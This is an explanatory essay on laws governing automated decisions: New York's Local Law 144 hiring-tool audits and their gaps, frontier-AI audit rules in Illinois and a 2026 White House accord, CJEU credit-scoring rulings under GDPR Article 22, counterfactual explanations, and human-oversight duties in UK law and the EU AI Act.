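The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help choose people for jobs or promotions. A typical example is a program that scores or ranks résumés. Screening counts as an employment decision, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The law can therefore apply long before anyone makes a final choice. It covers jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office.

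An employer that uses one of these tools has three duties:

1. It must make sure that an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year.
2. It must publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data and the number of applicants in each group.
3. It must tell candidates who live in the city, ten business days before using the tool, that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

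The notice must also explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability. But the employer does not have to offer every candidate a human assessment instead, so someone who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

The law bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The employer or vendor chooses the auditor without needing the city's approval. Vendors have no duties of their own under the law, although they usually build and maintain the software. As Wright and colleagues explain, the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

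Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. An employer with one violation a day could owe at most $547,500 a year.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The auditor compares groups of applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects people for the next stage, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor then calculates:

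*impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate*

Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 90 men and 54 women. The selection rate is 30 per cent for men and 27 per cent for women. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 27 ÷ 30, or 0.9. If the tool had advanced only 45 women, their rate would have been 22.5 per cent and their impact ratio 0.75.

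American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This convention, known as the four-fifths rule, is not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law, though it might be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

### What the ratio leaves out

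The impact ratio does not measure validity, which in hiring means whether the people a tool prefers are better at the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large pool but would be useless to the employer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found that some used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores. The city allows invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. An audit of random scores is likely to find little bias even if the real tool is biased.

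The law also does not require auditors to examine disability, age or pregnancy. A timed video game could disadvantage applicants with a motor impairment while treating men and women equally. The first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to sex and race could have missed that bias.

Under the department's guide, the law does not cover software that searches résumé banks, contacts potential candidates or invites applications, so an audit can miss bias in who is invited to apply. If a recruiting program invited 900 men and 100 equally qualified women to apply, and a second program then advanced 20 per cent of each, the audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.

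Another weakness of the scoring rate is that few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 51 men and 49 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and at the thresholds employers use.

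Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and 83 per cent of the 116 audits reported such gaps. An auditor may not fill them by guessing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could move the results. For a group with *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants of unknown identity, the true selection rate lies between:

*s ÷ (a + x)* and *(s + x) ÷ (a + x)*

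The lower figure would be correct if everyone of unknown identity belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure if it selected them all. In the example of 200 women and a ratio of 0.9, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 21.6 per cent (54 ÷ 250) to 41.6 per cent (104 ÷ 250). With the men's rate held at 30 per cent, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.39.

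When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the figure fell to 28 per cent. A ratio of 0.8 or more may therefore depend on people the auditor could not classify, though the bounds do not show that the tools discriminated.

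Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. Employers can pool their data with other users of the same software, even those hiring for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues thought JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably all posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. Readers often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from its own hiring.

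### A human decision-maker as a way out of the audit

The largest gap concerns which tools need an audit in the first place. The law applies only to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's final rules, this means that the employer does one of three things with the tool's score or ranking:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other single factor;
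- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Two employers might use the same software but weigh its score differently. The first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 per cent and references 25 per cent. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives the score and the interview 40 per cent each and references 20 per cent. It needs no audit as long as the score never overrules the interviewer. An applicant could receive the same unfair score from both employers but be protected by the law at only one.

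Soon after the city issued the rules, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) told clients that, outside the three cases, the rules appeared to let employers use a tool without an audit. A human in the loop is supposed to check the software, but that person's presence can also exempt it from an outside audit. The exemption depends on how much weight the employer gives the score, regardless of whether the recruiter has the time or information to disagree with it, or ever does. European law on solely automated decisions has a similar gap.

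The clause gives employers a reason to rely less on software, which some critics of hiring algorithms would welcome. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law. But an employer can also change its written procedure without changing how its recruiters work. Wright and colleagues know of no vendor whose product fully replaces human judgement in hiring, so for almost every tool on the market, whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output.

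They would define a covered tool by its purpose. Any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, whatever the employer said about how it used the result. That would remove the incentive to add a nominal decision-maker. Employers would also have to pay to audit tools that have only a small influence on hiring.

### Few audits and one violation

Between October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. The students searched as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. The search and a follow-up survey of the employers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

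These numbers do not show that more than 350 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the scope clause. Employers can also send notices by post or email, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer should have published one. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the city's whole job market.

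There is better evidence that employers chose which audits to publish. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In separate interviews, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market failed the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit showing low ratios before the students began their search. An employer may face less legal risk if it withholds a poor audit, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines.

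A year later, however, Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection, and in 53 per cent of its audits at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this figure can't be compared directly with nine out of 386, but some employers and vendors clearly did publish unflattering results. Few published any results at all, and the researchers found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

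The city did little to find employers with missing audits, summaries or notices. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites the public to report them on its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, but applicants cannot do so if they do not know that software screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit found the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

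The state's auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. The 17 instances are not proven violations, but the difference suggests that the department could have found more under the existing law.

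The audit made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. More inspections would help against employers that ignore the law but would do little about those that use the scope clause correctly, since they aren't breaking any rule.

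### Audit-washing and the case for better audits

In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School and Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, describe how audits can fail the public. The word "audit" has no agreed meaning for algorithms, so a company can commission a narrow test and present it as proof that its system is sound. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* summarises their warning that a bad audit is at best meaningless and at worst can distract from, or even excuse, the harm it should expose.

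New York's law required a calculation, and some companies made broader claims about what it proved. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit's dashboard showed every result in green, although all the data were test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Most of these companies may still have followed the city's rules.

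Goodman and Trehu want to keep audits, and argue that private auditors and public regulators together could hold companies to account if the standards are clear. Farley and Lansang (2025) propose a system based on financial auditing, in which governments require AI audits by professional auditors, set the standards and supervise the work. The audits would cover a system's data and model, and how an organisation uses the system. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that industry cannot credibly write the standards for its own audits, and that an audit by a company's own staff easily becomes a way to appear safe.

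Auditors also need enough access to test the system. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like through a secure connection without receiving the model's parameters. A vendor could then protect its trade secrets and still face a demanding examination. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep all audits in one public place.

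Some firms that sell audits accept much of this criticism. The auditing firm Eticas built software to help employers comply with Local Law 144. Its paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the law's metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of its data among the problems to solve.

The defenders can reasonably argue that New York tested a weak kind of audit. The city specified a formula but not what access auditors should get, let the audited party choose its auditor, and penalized only a missing audit or notice. In Bovens's terms, an employer has to supply information, but no forum has to judge it. A stronger law might also fail. Wright and colleagues note that air pollution researchers have found false data from third-party auditors as well as from the firms they monitored. Gerchick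 and colleagues expect that even their own ten recommendations would not be enough.

Local Law 144 has still had some value. Outsiders could study the tools only because employers published figures. Wright and colleagues think the law's most useful effect may be to make employers ask what their software does and whether they need it.

### Audits for AI developers in 2026

In 2026 lawmakers extended audits from employers to the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. Developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law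 takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Unlike New York's audit, the Illinois audit looks at how a developer carries out its own safety framework and at its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a shift from making companies describe how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work. The audit does not test whether a model treats a particular job applicant fairly. Because each developer writes its own framework, a company could in principle do well in the audit by following undemanding rules.

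The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the report to the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. The developer decides which redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the state also receives the redacted version (DLA Piper, 2026). The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

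The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, give an internal team the power to check the controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to develop their own standards, the arrangement Manheim and colleagues consider least credible.

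| | Who chooses the auditor | Who receives the findings | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer or vendor | The public, as a summary | The audit law requires no action, but other discrimination laws apply |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | State officials and the public, with redactions | Fines are possible if the developer violated the Act |
| White House accord | The company | A committee of the company's board | The committee must see that the company fixes the problem, with no legal penalty if it does not |

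In all three, the organisation being audited chooses its auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid harsh findings, even if it owns no shares in the client. Illinois at least gives a public official the power to act on what the auditor finds.

In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. He also signed SB 813, which sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. A registry does not by itself require any company to have an audit, but it could prevent companies from hiring the most lenient auditor they can find. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises the March 2026 version of the bill, which prohibited conflicts of interest and made a state agency responsible for handling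 reports of misconduct by auditors. New York's complaint page offers no equivalent for an applicant who believes that an auditor approved a tool based on invented scores.

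## Credit scores before the European Court of Justice

Audits under the New York and Illinois laws examine a tool or a company as a whole. European data protection law also gives people rights over individual decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone. In two cases about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on when a score counts as such a decision and what explanation a customer who is refused can demand.

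### The ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU treats the right as a prohibition, so a company can break the law even if the customer never objects.

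The article allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Article 15 contains a separate right of access, which entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

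These protections give companies a reason to add a token reviewer. Suppose a bank's software refuses loans and an employee confirms each refusal. At 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, the employee has 96 seconds for each. If that counts as a human decision, the bank needs no exception and can argue that it doesn't have to explain the software's logic to anyone. The London barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" has long worried lawyers for this reason.

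In joint guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities stated that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must be able to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority has since published more detailed guidance on these requirements.

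The guidelines do not bind the courts, although the CJEU cites them. They are also hard for a customer to use, because the bank can find out how often its staff depart from the software's recommendation, but the customer sees only a refusal with an employee's name on it. However, the GDPR requires the bank to demonstrate that it complies, so a regulator can ask for those figures.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

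SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, supplies banks and other clients with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. A woman whom the CJEU calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong.

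SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had not made any decision. The lender had made the decision but did not know how the score was calculated. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from either company. The judges asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

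The CJEU answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22, by checking three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The judges concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
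3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

Producing the score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The bureau must now satisfy one of the exceptions and answer questions about the logic of its scoring, even though the lender issues the refusal.

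The ruling did not by itself win OQ her case. The Wiesbaden court knew of only one German provision that might authorise the scoring. It doubted that this provision was valid, partly because the provision regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision is valid. If it is invalid, SCHUFA has no legal basis for the scoring and breaches the prohibition.

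Under the CJEU's test, how a lender uses a credit score matters more than who it says makes the decision. A bank whose written policy gives the final decision to a loan officer could still draw strongly on the score if the officer almost never departs from it. New York's audit law, by contrast, exempts an employer whose written procedure gives the software's score no more weight than an interview.

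The CJEU did not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another examines their accounts and refuses 55. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, but the second is harder to classify. The same score could count as a decision when the bureau sends it to one bank and as information when it sends it to the other, so the bureau would need to know how each client uses its scores. The case also concerned a score that one company supplies to another, so the court did not decide how much work an employee must do when a bank calculates its own scores.

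The reasoning could extend well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems often prepare decisions for others in the same way. A company that sells rankings of job applicants, for instance, might count as making decisions about them.

### A phone contract and the right to an explanation

OQ's case settled whether the bureau owes an explanation but not what the explanation must contain. That question arose from an Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it.

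The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The agency had told CK little beyond the fact that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that nobody could understand the score from that.

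CK then had to get the ruling enforced. The City of Vienna refused to do so, taking the view that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had disclosed nothing further. A second court, the Vienna Administrative Court, appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should provide:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
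- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the account she received. She had good reason to check it, because the information the agency had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

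In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if the calculation is complex. The explanation is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons.

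Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because most people could not follow either. The CJEU therefore did not adopt the expert's list as the standard, but it said that the agency must explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent to CK.

The ruling answered a question that had divided scholars, namely whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation of an individual decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not, since the phrase appeared only in the preamble, which is not binding. Others found the right in the binding words about "meaningful information". The CJEU used the preamble to interpret those words in the right of access.

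The judges also limited trade secrecy. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case assessment. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin, where the vendor withheld the formula from both him and the judge.

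A regulator or judge may still decide that the customer should not see the secret, and needs enough expertise to understand what the company hands over. The procedure can also be slow. CK won her case against the agency in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce the result when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested that it might be clear enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This closely resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their counterfactual is the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the outcome the person wanted.

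Finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem. A program tries altered versions of the person's data and looks for the one with the lowest value of:

*λ × (new score − target score)² + distance between the old and new data*

The first part penalises a version that misses the target, and the second penalises large changes. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is very small, changing nothing gives the lowest total, so the program raises λ until the new score is close enough to the target.

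Measuring distance requires a common scale, because €1,000 of income and one year of age are not comparable. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide each change by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on that variable. It is the median gap between individuals' values and the median value.

Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores 30 or more:

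*score = income in thousands of euros − 2 × debt in thousands of euros + address points*

An address earns 10 points in most of the city, but none in districts where many people have failed to repay loans. An applicant in one of those districts earns €36,000 and owes €8,000, so her score is 36 − 16 + 0, or 20. The typical difference between applicants is €8,000 for income and €5,000 for debt. The lender instructs the program to leave the address alone, since few people would move house to get a loan. It could then consider these changes:

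| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to €46,000 | 46 − 6 − 10 = 30 | 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 |
| Debt falls to €3,000 | 36 − 6 = 30 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |
| Income rises to €40,000 and debt falls to €5,000 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 4 ÷ 8 + 3 ÷ 5 = 1.1 |

The first row splits her 16-point deduction for debt into 6 points for the first €3,000 and 10 for the other €5,000, which she would repay in the second row. The second change has the shortest distance, so the lender tells her it would have approved the loan if she had owed €3,000 instead of €8,000.

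This is short, accurate and easy to understand. If she really owes €3,000, she now knows that the lender has the wrong figure and that correcting it would get her the loan. Otherwise she has a goal to work towards, though the lender has not promised to keep the same formula until she reaches it.

But the explanation depends on choices that the lender made. If it counted debt changes double, because few people can repay €5,000 quickly, the distance in the second row would be 2 and the program would recommend a higher income instead. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that many counterfactuals may be true at once and suggest giving people several, but the lender would still choose which ones. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued in 2020 that this gives decision-makers considerable power over the people they refuse. They also pointed out that facts about a person rarely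 change one at a time. Someone who changes jobs for a higher salary, for example, may lose points that the formula gives for long service.

The applicant's address shows a more serious weakness. She would have got the loan with the same income and debt if she had lived elsewhere in the city. The lender had a sensible reason not to advise her to move house, but this left out the part of the formula she would be most likely to challenge. Even if the lender told her about the address, she could not tell from the counterfactual whether people in her district are really less likely to repay, or whether it is fair to judge her by her neighbours. Pamuk's objection that such advice does not let people judge the rule behind it applies fully here.

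The CJEU's standard would help her a little. A company must let the customer understand which of her personal data it used, so an explanation that mentions only her debt should not be enough if the lender also used her address. She could then ask about the address, and a regulator could check whether the lender had good grounds for using it.

### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package described in Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The main dispute concerns the exception for contracts. The Commission wanted to rule out a strict reading under which automation is "necessary" only if no human could make the decision.

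The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was divided or at least changed its mind. Its first draft dropped the amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups. By 21 May 2026 the idea had returned in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs in a law's preamble. Under this recital, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also make it. A recital is not binding by itself, but the CJEU's judgment on explanations shows how much influence one can have.

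The argument for the change is that the strict reading makes the exception almost useless, because a human could in principle decide nearly any loan application, even at an online lender that receives thousands a day and promises an answer within minutes. The draft recital states the aim of the change as "greater legal certainty". The change might also give lenders less reason to add a token reviewer, since they could automate decisions openly. Their customers would keep their rights to an explanation and to human intervention.

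EDRi opposes the change because companies could justify automated decisions more easily whenever a contract is involved. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) develops this objection in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, arguing that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. Under the draft recital, companies should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but the comparison does not include a human decision. The right to human intervention also helps only customers who know about it and have the time to use it.

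Both sides are describing the same effect, which is that the wording would become clearer in a way that favours companies. How much protection people lose depends on whether the human review they can request after a decision is better than the review companies would otherwise have added before it.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Another part of that position could affect people who, like CK, depend on the right of access. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a company could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate an "abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests purely to cause harm. Negotiations with the European Parliament start once its members agree their own position, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise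 privacy concerns* reports. Until the two institutions adopt a common text, Article 22 keeps the wording that the CJEU interpreted.

### Meaningful human involvement in British law

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, write the regulators' answer to token review into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

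The Act does not define "meaningful" further. In guidance on AI that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, rejects routine approval, as the European guidelines do. It expects reviewers to weigh the software's recommendation against all the available data, which would be difficult for an employee with 96 seconds for each refusal.

At the same time, the Act relaxed the prohibition. Companies must still satisfy strict conditions to automate significant decisions using sensitive data. For most other decisions, they no longer need a contract, consent or a specific law, and can rely on nearly any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest it.

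Supporters argue that the new law is easier to understand than a ban with exceptions and lets firms automate routine decisions, while its safeguards protect anyone who receives a bad one. Critics reply that companies had to justify automation before using it under the old law, whereas individuals often have to complain afterwards under the new one. A British lender could refuse OQ automatically by citing a legitimate business interest. She would have a right to ask for a person to review her application, but she would have to exercise it herself.

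It is also uncertain whether a British credit bureau makes a decision when it sends a lender a score. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them because the CJEU delivered it after the UK had left the EU's legal system. Ministers could settle some of these questions, since the Act lets them make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could explicitly exclude token review, or approve a procedure in which the reviewer has little to do.

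## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight and the case against such duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 specifies what an overseer must be able to do in more detail than British law, which leaves "meaningful" human involvement undefined. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to appoint suitable overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that such duties rest on a mistaken belief that people can correct algorithms, and that they make bad systems easier to adopt.

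### What developers must build

High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, assesses creditworthiness or helps decide who qualifies for public benefits. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes alone, but Article 14 also covers software that advises a human decision-maker. A company therefore can't avoid Article 14 by adding a nominal reviewer to software that profiles people.

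The Act calls the developer the provider and the organisation that uses the system the deployer. Before selling a system, the provider must identify oversight measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting. It can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

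1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

Suppose a welfare office buys a model that scores benefit applications for possible fraud. The provider might publish the model's error rates for different groups, make officials record their own view before they see the score, and show which facts raised the score. It might also let an official clear a file without a supervisor's permission, and let a manager switch off the scoring without stopping anyone's payments.

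The duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because an overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The overseer's task may also be harder than the list suggests, because Article 14 aims particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer therefore has to catch the errors that the engineers could not remove.

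Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person would accept 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But if they look at the same blurred photograph and the same high score, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 20 per cent.

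EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In those settings, a person can lose their liberty because of a false match.

### What deployers must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

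The deployer remains free to organise its own staff. A bank could train an employee and authorise her to overrule the software, and still give her only 96 seconds for each refusal. "Necessary support" may require more time than that, but neither article sets a minimum. In a chapter summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses effective oversight in terms of the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Article 14's list mostly concerns authority and understanding. The working environment depends largely on the deployer, which has to pay for any extra time.

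Some organisations already seem to treat the duty as paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as if it proved oversight. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns more broadly that human involvement under EU technology law may provide the appearance of oversight without the substance.

Regulators will also find compliance hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit the duty of effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but has to study people at work to learn whether they resist automation bias.

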